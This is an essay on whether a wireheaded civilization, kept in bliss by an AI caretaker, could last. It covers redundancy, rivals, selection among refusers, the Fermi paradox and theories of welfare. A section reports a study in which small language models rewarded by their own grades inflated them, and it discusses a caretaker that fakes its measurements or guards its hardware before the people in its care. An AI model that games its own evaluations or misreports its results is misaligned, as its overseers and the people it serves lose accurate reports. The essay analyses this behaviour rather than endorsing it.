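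They regard the arguments about storage and defence as solid. They are less sure about giving AI systems the right goals and keeping them from drifting, because they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and say the arguments support a probability of at least 20%. These estimates of what is possible are little evidence about whether anyone would create such a society, and no evidence about whether anyone would do so for the sake of wireheads.

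A caretaker that has to keep human bodies alive has a harder job than the one they describe. They dismiss natural pandemics as a threat, because AI doesn't run on biological hardware and wouldn't need people for anything. But a plague could kill everyone in the caretaker's care and leave the caretaker itself undamaged. They also expect an AI civilization to survive years of darkness after an asteroid impact by using nuclear power or stored energy. People in beds would also need several years of food produced without sunlight.

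Cost is another difficulty, though it may be temporary. Finnveden and colleagues consider giving every person a full-time AI watcher with the computing power of a human brain. In 2022, hardware with roughly that power rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, an AI nurse for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the output of the world economy. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues cite historical declines in the price of computing by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. The cost would also be lower because most wireheads wouldn't need a nurse's full attention.

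### Ten copies and one shared cause

Suppose the caretaker has ten complete copies of itself in different places, each with a 1% chance of being lost in any year, and the surviving copies rebuild any lost one before the next year begins. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The average wait for such a loss would be billions of times the present age of the universe.

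Survival here depends mostly on rebuilding lost copies. If nobody rebuilt them, there would be an even chance that all ten would be gone within about 270 years.

If a single cause could also destroy every copy at once, with a chance of one in a million each year, the chance of surviving a million years would be about 37% (0.999999 to the power of a million), even with a thousand copies. With three copies, the chance of losing them all to independent failures is already one in a million a year, so with four or more, nearly all of the danger comes from the shared cause. To have a 99% chance of lasting a million years, the caretaker would have to reduce the shared risk to about one in a hundred million a year.

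One in a million is a realistic figure. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse, or one in a million per year. They argue that a well-prepared AI civilization would do much better, since it could deflect asteroids and wouldn't depend on the sun. That seems plausible for asteroids and volcanoes. They are unsure how much control an institution would need, mainly because of cybersecurity, since a single hack might cause worldwide trouble in a highly centralized world.

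AIs could also share a mistake in reasoning. A commenter in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* imagines a civilization that has permanently committed to maximizing pleasure. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new design of hedonium would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but nearly all the civilization's AIs have a flaw that makes them accept it, so they start building something that isn't what the founders wanted. A vote among a million copies wouldn't help, because they would all make the same mistake.

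One of the authors replied that a cautious civilization could confine most of its AIs to narrow jobs, let a few work on technology, and allow none to do anything like philosophy, though the author thought this a bad idea. The commenter doubted that any filter could recognize every misleading argument in advance. The author also thought that a civilization with plenty of time and an open mind would probably find its errors. But a wireheaded civilization would depend on a caretaker whose job is to keep everything the same. Such a caretaker would be closed-minded by design, so this reassurance applies least to a wireheaded civilization.

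### Rivals

Karnofsky (2021) had defended a similar claim about digital societies in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, two years before *AGI and Lock-in*. He argued that their members wouldn't die, their rulers could monitor everything, and a virtual world could be programmed to reset whenever some key feature changed. He was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had objected on the blog Overcoming Bias that such a society would still have to compete with others. Karnofsky conceded that technology seems less likely to end competition than to end ageing or natural disasters, but he suggested three ways competition might end anyway. The first group to develop advanced AI might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

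Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, attacked the idea again when the philosopher William MacAskill defended a version of it. Hanson pointed out that cities, firms and nations don't die of old age, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". He also doubted that any single power would take over the world, and expected that if one did, it would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

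The point about immortality is a good one. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Software rot is less of a worry for this caretaker, because programs mostly stop working when the systems around them change, and a stagnant civilization could keep those systems the same. A billion years is also long enough for nearly everything people fear about a wireheaded civilization to happen.

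Rivals on Earth are the stronger objection. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition will probably shape the future unless there is a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a large advantage for defence. His example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they could support more people on the same land. They therefore won the fights over territory, and farming spread without anyone choosing it.

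A society that spends its surplus on maintaining wireheads would be at a similar disadvantage. If it grew by 1% a year and a rival by 2%, the rival's size relative to it would increase by a factor of 2.7 in a century and about 140 in five centuries. Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* that selection favours creatures that act as if they wanted many descendants, and a caretaker devoted to wireheads has a different goal. It would have to persuade its rivals to stop competing, defeat them, or defend itself well enough to hold them off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments of indefinite length, which would make a permanent truce more credible. If everyone wireheaded under a single caretaker, there would be no such rivals, so a partly wireheaded civilization is more fragile in this respect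 than a completely wireheaded one.

### Happiness and its measure

Even an unchallenged caretaker can fail at its job. It can't observe happiness directly, so it has to rely on signs such as button presses, facial expressions, brain activity or what people tell it. If it went by button presses, it would move everyone's electrode to the site that produced the most craving, and its records would show improvement whether or not people were happier.

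Random measurement errors alone can mislead a caretaker that tries many settings. Suppose it tries 1,000 settings on one person. Their true effects on hedonic tone follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and its measurements have random errors with the same standard deviation. On average, the setting with the best score will appear about 4.6 points better than the mean, but half of that lead will come from measurement error, so its true effect will be only about 2.3 points better.

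The person would still be better off, and the caretaker could reduce the error by measuring again. Repeated measurement doesn't help with craving, because craving raises the number of presses every time. To correct that error, someone has to know that presses are the wrong thing to count. When Portenoy's patient begged for help, her relatives could tell that her use of the stimulator didn't mean she was content, but a caretaker that counted presses would have concluded that she was doing well.

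### A caretaker that grades itself

A caretaker that learns from reward might go further and tamper with the measurements. Ring and Orseau's delusion box shows why in theory, and *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests a simple version with real AI systems.

They begin with a short proof. Suppose an agent can always cheat and earn the maximum reward of 1 per step, while honest work earns at most *r* < 1. An agent that works honestly on the first step gets at most *r* for it, and the best it can do afterwards is cheat forever. It therefore ends up at least 1 − *r* behind an agent that cheated from the start, however much they care about the future.

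Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: telling whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news story in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After every round, the training made the model more likely to repeat whatever had earned a better reward than usual.

In the control runs, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In a second set of runs, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third set, the reward was the model's own grade.

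The difference was greatest for summaries. When Llama's own grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the real quality of its summaries stayed at about 0.05 on the same scale. In the control runs both were about 0.20. The average gap between grade and quality was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. When the grades didn't affect the reward, the gap was still about 0.55 for summaries, so more than half the exaggeration there occurred without any incentive. On the other two tasks, the gap without that incentive was close to zero or negative.

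It is unsurprising that the models inflated their grades, since the third set of runs rewarded only high grades. The models are also tiny by today's standards, and they could cheat by writing down a number. The finding that matters more for the caretaker is that inflation was worst where quality was hardest to judge, because judging happiness is much more like judging a summary than checking arithmetic. Mistral got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a caretaker might do much of its job properly and still report far more bliss than there was.

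Africa and Ting conclude that keeping grades separate from reward removes the immediate incentive to cheat, at least in models of this size. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades anyway, for example to influence whether people deploy it. Separation also requires an independent grader. Their control runs used correct answers and reference summaries for this, but everyone who could check the caretaker's work would be in bed. A second AI could check it, but might share the first one's faults if both came from the same training.

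The proof assumes that cheating stays possible forever, but a machine can't keep cheating if it lets its power station fail. A short-sighted caretaker might grade itself 1 every day until the power failed. One that planned ahead would protect its hardware, as Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer does, and would feed the people in its care only if that helped keep the hardware safe.

### Who is still pursuing goals

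These failures favor a simpler caretaker. A set of pumps, valves and thermostats has no reward to fake and can't adopt a new theory of hedonium. Stapledon's automatic regulator was of this kind. But simple machinery lacks foresight, as Franke's machines did. It can replace a worn part from a store of spares, but it can't predict that the metal for new spares will run out in two hundred years, or detect an asteroid in time to deflect it.

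A caretaker meant to last a million years has to forecast, plan, and sometimes invent. The institution described in *AGI and Lock-in* does all of this. It tests the loyalty of its own members, debates hard cases, watches for threats, and could send expeditions to other stars before the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. A civilization with such a caretaker would have handed its goals over to something else, and those goals would still guide most of what happened on the planet.

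It is then unclear whether the civilization is wireheaded. Finnveden and colleagues expect a future with far more AI systems than humans. If those systems count as members of the society, most of its members are busy and it doesn't meet the definition. If they count as equipment, the society does meet the definition, but its equipment makes all the decisions. Assadi would say that humanity chose such a future if some group of people decided the AIs' goals. That description fits a society that voted for its caretaker much better than one whose caretaker arose by accident.

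The AI systems might also have experiences of their own. They would then be another class of carers who go without bliss so that others can have it, but they couldn't leave, and the institution would reset their minds whenever they began to have doubts. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems could matter morally, and that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems. They think it may be possible to design minds that such treatment wouldn't harm.

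## Whether the state could last against change from within

Suppose the machinery never fails. A wireheaded civilization could still end because its own members, or their descendants, turned away from it. If *q*, the yearly chance of leaving, stays constant, the chance of lasting *T* years is

(1 − *q*)^*T* ≈ e^(−*qT*)

If change from within has a constant chance *q* of ending the state each year, the chance that the state lasts *T* years falls to one half when *qT* reaches about 0.69. For at least even odds of lasting a thousand years, *q* must be at most about 1 in 1,400. For a million years, it must be at most about 1 in 1.4 million.

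Nobody could confirm a number that small by watching. If a society has gone *T* years without an exit, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of *q* above about 3/*T*. After ten thousand years without an exit, *q* could still be as high as 1 in 3,300, and showing that it was below 7 × 10⁻⁷ would take more than four million such years. So any claim that the state would last a million years has to rest on an explanation of how people could leave it and what would stop them.

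The yearly chance of failure might also fall over time. William MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity" in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the very distant future. Leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to make themselves secure for the next 20, then for the next 40, and so on. If each period carries a 10% risk of failure, the regime has about a 17% chance of surviving 17 periods, a total of 1.3 million years, but it will still fail eventually. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of never failing.

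In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem likewise expected an old civilization to be "less mortal" than a young one, because it would have learned to control more of what threatened it. But wireheads learn nothing, so their *q* would fall only if a caretaker learned for them or if they gradually lost the ability to leave.

### People who stop

Individual users might stop because the pleasure faded or a fault cut the current, but that alone wouldn't end the civilization. If 1% of users stop each year, and 10% of those who have stopped start again each year, the share of people abstaining settles at about 9%.

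A high rate of relapse is plausible. Turchin and Denkenberger expect withdrawal to bring craving, and they warn that intense stimulation can leave people unable to enjoy anything else. They compare the memory of extreme pleasure to post-traumatic stress because it keeps intruding. The comparison is speculative, but it fits Portenoy's patient, who demanded her stimulator back after every short break.

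The civilization is in danger only if people who quit cause others to quit. Let *R* be the average number of people each quitter causes to quit. If *R* is 0.9, a chain of quitting involves ten people on average and then dies out. If *R* is 1.1, a chain that starts with one person has about an 18% chance of growing without limit. With eight billion users, even a one-in-a-million chance per year of quitting unprompted would start 8,000 chains a year, and with an *R* of 1.1, some of those started in the first year would almost certainly grow without limit.

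If quitters could only argue, *R* would probably be close to zero, since people in constant bliss have no reason to listen. It could be much higher if quitters could reach the switches. Someone who turned off the current to a ward of a hundred strangers would need only two of them to stay awake and do the same elsewhere for quitting to spread. The layout of the wards might therefore matter more than the quitters' arguments.

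### Refusers who have more children

People who refuse wireheading could come to outnumber users without persuading anyone, if they raised more children than users did and those children refused too. Turchin and Denkenberger think natural selection would probably end wireheading this way. They suggest some minds would come to be guided less by reward and more by rules about what they ought to do. They also speculate that wild animals have good protection against hacking their own reward systems because species without it died out.

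This kind of selection requires differences that parents pass on to their children. Turchin and Denkenberger mention variation in dopamine receptors, which affects how easily people become addicted. They also report that three of five monkeys with unlimited access to the same stimulant survived a month-long experiment, although nobody showed that the survivors had inherited any resistance. Parents could also pass on such differences through upbringing, as long as refusers' children mostly turned out like their parents.

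Let *x* be the refusers' share of the population, *x*₀ their share at the start, and *s* the amount by which their yearly growth rate exceeds that of the users. Then

*x*/(1 − *x*) = *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀) · e^(*st*)

If refusers start at 0.1% of the population and grow 1% a year faster than users, they reach 10% in about 470 years, half in about 690 and 99% in about 1,150. The society would stop being a wireheaded civilization well before the halfway point, because the definition requires nearly everyone to be stimulated. With 25 years to a generation, refusing couples would need to raise an average of only 2.6 children to have this advantage over users who just replace themselves.

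| Refusers at the start | Years to reach half, growing 0.01% a year faster | 0.1% faster | 1% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 46,000 | 4,600 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 69,000 | 6,900 | 690 |
| 1 in a million | 138,000 | 13,800 | 1,380 |
| 2 people in 8 billion | 221,000 | 22,100 | 2,210 |

The starting number of refusers makes little difference. Leaving aside inbreeding and bad luck, the descendants of just two refusers would be the majority within a million years if their reproductive advantage were 0.0022% a year, or about one extra surviving child for every 1,800.

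The extreme case of the argument is what Gómez-Emilsson calls a pure replicator, an intelligence that is indifferent to how conscious experience feels, whether its own or anyone else's. Because it puts everything into surviving and reproducing, even if that means constant suffering, it has an advantage over anyone who spends resources on making life pleasant. One of his examples, borrowed from Robin Hanson, is a population of digital workers who do boring work almost all the time in return for the chance to be copied. He concludes that wireheading on a single kind of euphoria is an "evolutionary dead-end" unless someone finds a way around its problems.

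His reasoning comes from evolutionary game theory. To stay dominant for long, a strategy has to do well against other strong strategies and against copies of itself, and resist strategies that exploit its particular weakness. That weakness can go unnoticed for a long time. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players can each cooperate or cheat, a population that always cooperates does very well until a few players who always cheat arrive. A planet of wireheads might likewise be peaceful for centuries only because nobody had yet tried to take its land and power stations.

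But refusers need not resemble pure replicators. A religious community that loved its children and thought stimulation sinful would do just as well in the model. Enjoying life is a handicap only if it leaves people with fewer descendants. Pure replicators become a worry later, when the refusers have won and are competing with one another.

Gómez-Emilsson hopes to avoid that outcome by making bliss profitable. His wireheads would explore unusual states of consciousness and sell other people the instructions for reaching them. He admits that a society of pure replicators would have no use for these instructions, so the plan works only if enough customers still care how they feel.

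### What would break the selection argument

The model assumes that refusal passes from parents to children. Suppose refusers raise 28% more children per generation than users, the same 1% yearly advantage, but some of those children take up stimulation. If more than 22% do, refusers' share of the population shrinks. If 30% do, and one in a thousand users' children becomes a refuser, refusers level off at about 1% of the population.

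A loss of 22% per generation seems quite possible for a community living next to a free supply of bliss. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that availability strongly affects how much of a drug people use, and they expect that nearly everyone would sometimes feel the urge to press a working pleasure button. But the children who stayed would tend to have the most resistant temperaments or the strictest parents, so the loss might fall from one generation to the next.

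Selection also determines only the refusers' share of the population, not their number. If refusers declined by 1% a year and users by 2%, refusers would come to make up half the population after 690 years, but their number would have fallen from eight million to about 8,000. This is why Turchin and Denkenberger ask whether humanity would have enough time to adapt. They worry that the temptation might survive even a social collapse, because the means of stimulation, such as plants engineered to produce drugs, could outlast the society that made them.

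The argument also fails if some power keeps refusers from multiplying. It could sterilize them, limit their land or kill them. MacAskill cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350. So force can eliminate a minority that passes its beliefs on to its children, though in this case it took well over a century.

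Finally, selection on birth rates stops if nobody has children. That has to include the refusers, because if only the wireheads stopped having children, the refusers' advantage would grow.

### Immortal members, designed children and fixed desires

MacAskill argues that a society could settle into a lasting state even if none has stayed the same for long so far. He compares societies to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot. He thinks they have kept changing largely because people die, can't determine what the next generation will value, and can't build institutions that reliably serve their goals after they are gone. Advanced technology could remove all of these limits. He isn't confident that it will, but he thinks it is likely enough to matter.

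Values can drift with each new generation. A million years is 40,000 generations of 25 years, so for a wireheading society to have even odds of lasting that long, the chance that any one generation turns against wireheading has to be below about 1 in 58,000. A new ruler can also reverse a policy quickly. In England, Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass, and she went on to execute scores of Catholics.

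If nobody died, there would be no need for new generations, and the people who had chosen wireheading could go on choosing it. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But immortal refusers who had children or copied themselves would still grow in number relative to immortal users who did neither. A reader commenting on a summary of Forethought's essay *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* raises much the same objection, asking whether natural selection wouldn't still operate among several immortal beings with conflicting values.

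A society that could choose its children's preferences could give them a liking for stimulation and no wish for anything else. MacAskill thinks this ability could entrench whatever moral views were common when the technology arrived, even without a dictator. He cites Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Moral progress may work the same way, in which case it would stop once parents could ensure that their children agreed with them.

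Adults might also change their own desires permanently. MacAskill's examples are a religious zealot who makes doubt impossible and a partisan who makes party loyalty irrevocable. Someone who wanted constant pleasure, and wanted never to stop wanting it, would have no motive to undo the change or give up the pleasure. A blog post, *Authenticity and the Fermi paradox*, suggests that beings living in virtual worlds could keep reprogramming their goals until there was no chance they would ever want to come out.

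Zero failures would be hard to achieve across a whole population. If the procedure had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in each person, it would fail in eight people on average out of eight billion, with only a 0.03% chance of no failures. If those eight could have children, their descendants would dominate in the long run. If they couldn't, and had no access to other people's switches, they would change nothing.

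### Stable in itself, or only enforced

If all enforcement stopped for a while and a few thousand people woke up, the state would be stable in itself if they drifted back to stimulation and left no descendants who refused it. If the number of people who stayed awake grew instead, the state had depended on enforcement.

In a society of ordinary people who have children, craving would probably pull most of those who woke up back to their beds within days. But a few might not go back, and over some centuries their descendants could become the majority. To withstand this selection, the society needs a power that keeps people who refuse the pleasure from multiplying.

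That power would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose refusers make ten attempts a year to found a community out of its reach, and every attempt it misses eventually succeeds. To keep *q* below 7 × 10⁻⁷, it could miss at most one attempt in 14 million. If designed or fixed desires reduced the attempts to one a century, it could miss up to one in 14,000. Changing what people want would therefore do far more for stability than better policing.

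MacAskill makes a related point about dictatorship. A ruler who knew for certain that the citizens would never rebel would have no need to watch them, so a regime of designed citizens could last without being totalitarian. But someone would have to choose the design for every generation, and if they changed their mind, the next generation would be different. The citizens would still be controlled, through how they were designed as children rather than through the police.

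The state would be most likely to last without enforcement if its people didn't die, couldn't reproduce and had permanently fixed their desires. There would be no new generations to drift away from it and no refusers to multiply, and it could survive a few people waking up. But it could come about only if every refuser accepted the change or was forced to, so it would probably need a period of enforcement first.

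MacAskill objects to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because some of the most important cases involve powerful people who could change the society but never will. Wireheads with fixed desires would be like that if they could still reach the off switch. From outside, a society that can't leave and one that never wants to would look the same, but repairing the switch could free only the first. Rivals on Earth or alien settlers could still end a society that had no way out from within.

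### Whether aliens are silent because they wirehead

If no civilization ever gave up wireheading once it began, that might explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and an expanding species could settle it in a few million years, so we should have seen one by now. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox. David Brin counts more than a hundred proposed answers in *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (Cato Unbound, 2014). With so many other possible explanations, the silence alone is very weak evidence for wireheading.

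The Conversation traces one version to the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who suggested at a 1971 conference on the search for extraterrestrials that civilizations collapse inwards into meditative and intoxicated bliss rather than expand outwards. This was probably the meeting in Soviet Armenia whose proceedings Sagan (1973) edited as *Communication with extraterrestrial intelligence (CETI)*. Stent had already connected Olds's rats with hippie drug use, which he took as a sign of where civilizations were heading.

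The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed a version without electrodes in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2006). He argues that no evolved mind can track reproductive success directly, so it has to follow cues such as tasty food and attractive mates, and that technology gets better at faking these cues much faster than minds get better at resisting the fakes. In his account, aliens therefore become addicted to computer games, forget to colonize space, and mostly die out gradually as they spend more on their pleasures and less on their children. This is closer to Lem's artificial worlds than to wireheading, but the same argument would apply to a device that delivered pleasure without any cues.

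Lem often gets credit for the idea, although the hidden civilizations he described weren't seeking pleasure. He did supply what is probably the best objection to the wireheading answer. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner had proposed that civilizations are rarely visible because they last only a few thousand years on average. Lem replied that the average doesn't settle the matter, because a few unusually long-lived civilizations would keep spreading and building things on a scale that astronomers could detect. They would transform the galaxy, unlike a few unusually fast particles in a gas, which make no difference to the whole.

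Wireheading faces the same difficulty. Suppose the galaxy has produced 1,000 civilizations capable of spreading. It is more likely than not that all of them stayed home only if each had less than about a 1 in 1,400 chance of escaping the trap. If each had 100 factions that could act independently, the chance per faction must be below about 1 in 144,000. A faction wouldn't need to be large. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A faction that controlled a millionth of that output could collect an hour's worth in 114 years.

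Miller accepts that some lineages would resist by evolving more self-control and a horror of virtual entertainment, drugs and contraception. He thinks religious fundamentalists and anti-consumerist activists have already begun to do so. He writes that these "practical-minded breeders will inherit the earth", and that similar aliens may have inherited a few other planets. But this concession leaves it unexplained why we haven't detected any aliens. Those few planets are the exceptions Lem had in mind, and unless they are very rare or very recent, their inhabitants should have spread far enough for us to notice.

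The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev held nearly the opposite view to Stent's. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017), he argued that civilizations will always meet problems that require them to act on a larger scale. His claim about every civilization is no better supported than Stent's. But one civilization that kept expanding would be enough to fill the galaxy, so the galaxy would stay unfilled only if Stent were right about nearly all of them.

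Defenders of the wireheading answer can object that multiplying the probabilities assumes each civilization's fate is independent. If the temptation follows from how every evolved mind works, civilizations might all fail for the same reason. This is a fair point, and the best part of Miller's argument. But a shared temptation can still lead to different outcomes, as it does with drugs, to which people respond in widely different ways. The objection holds only if the temptation is strong enough to overwhelm all such differences, on every planet, before anyone leaves for the stars.

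Self-modification is a better defence. If beings can remove their own desire to leave, as *Authenticity and the Fermi paradox* suggests, selection has no time to act on those who do. It can still act on those who decline, so each planet would also need a single power that made every faction comply. That would reduce the 100 factions in the calculation to one.

However, such a power might well be visible. Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer protects itself, and a caretaker that was as protective of its wireheads would have reasons to store energy, watch nearby stars and stop rivals from forming there. A caretaker that wanted as much pleasure as possible would have reason to turn other planets into hedonium. Such caretakers could explain the silence only if nearly every civilization had one that suppressed all dissent at home for millions of years yet took almost no interest in the rest of the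 galaxy.

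## Whether the inhabitants would be living well

In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked whether people who spent most of their time stimulating their own brains would have a good society. His discussion is probably the earliest full philosophical treatment of a wireheaded civilization. As a utilitarian, Smart judged actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, and he wanted to know what welfare consists of.

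Smart began with Olds and Milner's rats and imagined a bald man with several electrodes in his skull, one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. At first he supposed that the man might enjoy this so much that he neglected everything else. If everyone did the same, the human race might die out. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, can object to that because extinction ends pleasure. Smart then supposed that the man did his full share of work and spent a few hours at the switch in the evening, with no ill effects. Finally, he supposed that medicine, farming and engineering had advanced enough for most people to spend most of their time this way without hunger, disease or squalor.

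These changes remove the usual hedonist defence of demanding activities. Jeremy Bentham thought pushpin, a simple game, was as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure, but his followers can still prefer poetry for its results. Smart imagines an easygoing man who enjoys himself hugely and his ambitious brother, who may be discontented but discovers a cure or a better way of farming that lets many easygoing people live in comfort. Once machines supply that comfort, the ambitious brother's work is no longer needed. Smart concludes that a pure hedonist would have to call the final society satisfactory.

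Most of us, Smart included, still don't want to be electrode operators. He explained this by distinguishing being contented in a state from being contented now at the prospect of it. The two usually go together. But when Smart bought a cable car ticket, he knew he would soon wish he hadn't, yet he would have been annoyed if someone had refused to sell him one. Conversely, we may be certain that we would be perfectly satisfied as electrode operators from tomorrow onwards and still be dismayed at the prospect today.

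Smart held that when we call people happy, we are partly describing them as contented and enjoying themselves, and partly expressing our own liking for the way they live. Two utilitarians could therefore agree on every fact about the operators and disagree about whether they were happy. Smart thought moral judgements ultimately express attitudes, so he saw no further fact that could settle the disagreement.

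This explains our reluctance but doesn't justify it, since people dread operations they are later glad to have had. Children who had grown up using the switch would be quite contented at the prospect of more, so by Smart's account they could call each other happy, and they might pity us.

### Three accounts of a good life

Hedonists can answer this question most easily, by adding up the pleasure in a life. If a person's hedonic tone averages 2 points over 80 years, the total is 160 point-years. A wirehead held at 9 points passes that total before the age of 18. So if the pleasure is real and lasting, a hedonist should prefer 18 years of stimulation to 80 years of fairly pleasant ordinary life.

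*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the two main alternatives to hedonism. According to desire theories, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. According to objective list theories, several different things are good for you, such as knowledge, friendship and perhaps pleasure.

A desire theory has to specify whether a person's past desires count as well as her present ones. Suppose a woman wants to finish a novel, see her children grow up and never become a wirehead, and then someone wires her up by force. Now she wants only for the current to continue, and it does. If her old desires still count, her life has gone badly, although she will never notice. But if every old desire counted, a contented doctor of forty would be worse off because he wanted to drive trains when he was six.

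If only her new desires count, the theory implies that what her captor did was good for her, and so is anything else that gives people easily satisfied desires. A compromise is to count each desire only while the person has it, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because her old desires lapse when the current starts and she counts as doing well from then on.

The problem is worse for people born into the society, because they have no earlier desires that living there could frustrate. A desire theorist could appeal to what they would want if they knew what they were missing. But someone who had tried both lives might prefer whichever one they were living when asked. Smart supposed that his operators would not change places with anyone.

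It is also unclear how to score a person who wants almost nothing. Smart notes that if contentment is the absence of unsatisfied desires, a stone comes close to it, since it has no desires. He suggests that pleasure also requires some satisfied desires. Suppose an ordinary person gets 70 of the 100 things she wants, while a wirehead wants one thing and gets it. The wirehead has the higher share of desires satisfied, at 100% against 70%. But if the score is the number of satisfied desires minus the number of unsatisfied ones, the ordinary person scores 40, the wirehead 1 and the stone 0.

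Weighting desires by their strength could reverse this again. If the wirehead's one desire is 50 times as strong as each of the other person's desires, the wirehead has a surplus of 50 and the other person has 40. But then a caretaker could improve people's lives by making their addiction worse, as long as the current never ran out. That is hard to believe, which suggests that satisfying a desire isn't always worth much if a device created the desire.

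Objective list theories seem less favorable to wireheading, but whether they rank a wirehead's life below an ordinary one depends on how the goods on the list combine. Suppose an ordinary life scores 5 each for pleasure, knowledge and friendship, while a wirehead's life scores 100 for pleasure and 0 for the other two. If we add the scores, the wirehead's life gets 100 and the ordinary life gets 15. If we multiply them, the ordinary life gets 125 and the wirehead's life gets 0, however much pleasure it contains.

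Smart used multiplication as a rough analogy for how two earlier utilitarians, John Stuart Mill and G. E. Moore, judged the value of an experience. For Mill, the value is like *x* × *y* × *z*, where *x* is pleasantness and the other letters stand for further qualities. For Moore, it is more like (*x* + 1) × *y* × *z*, so an experience can be worth something without being pleasant. Under both formulas, bliss with none of the other qualities is worth nothing. Someone who adds the qualities instead must either cap the value of pleasure or accept that enough of it would make up for losing everything else.

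### Nozick's machine

The best-known argument against hedonism concerns simulated experiences rather than direct pleasure. In 1974 Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain. He expected most people to refuse, and gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, as well as have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone in a tank isn't brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine would limit us to a reality no deeper than what people can make.

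Nozick argued that if only experiences mattered to us, we would use a machine that improved them. He thought we would refuse, and inferred that other things matter to us too. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) lists 28 philosophers who treated this argument as a refutation of hedonism or of every theory that makes welfare depend only on our mental states.

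Desire theorists usually think that the argument doesn't threaten their view, because most people want to live in the real world. Bramble (2016) questions this in *The Experience Machine*. Some people do want to enter the machine, and a desire theorist seems bound to say that they would be better off inside. A desire theorist seems bound to say the same about anyone who sincerely wants to be a wirehead.

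Someone in Nozick's machine believes in a novel and a friend that don't exist, whereas a wirehead need not be deceived about anything. If deception is what makes the machine bad, wireheading is better. But plain bliss lacks even the appearance of activity, so Nozick's first two reasons for refusing the machine apply more strongly to wireheading. People who would accept his machine might therefore still refuse an electrode.

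### What people choose when someone asks them

Nozick guessed how people would answer. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a survey that reversed the question. He asked 72 American students to imagine that they were already living in a machine and to say whether they wanted to disconnect. One group of 24 was told nothing about their real lives, another was told that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, and the last was told that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

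Weijers tested seven scenarios on first-year philosophy and marketing students, with about 80 answering each of the two versions in the table below. One was Nozick's. In the other, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine without noticing, and that nearly all his best experiences happened there. The students had to say whether life in the machine or in reality would now be best for Boris, ignoring the effect on his family. Boris is equally used to both lives, so neither is the status quo.

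Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill in 2018. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so it is nearer to wireheading than the machine. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), 140 American adults considered a machine built for one person. Another 101 considered the same machine in a scenario where all their family and friends had entered machines of their own.

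| Survey | Situation | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Short version of Nozick's offer | 29% |
| Weijers (2018) | Machine for one person | 42% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, no details of real life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life is wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Pill | 53% |
| Weijers (2013) | Boris, half his life in each | 55% |
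| Weijers (2018) | Family and friends already in machines | 68% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life is prison | 87% |

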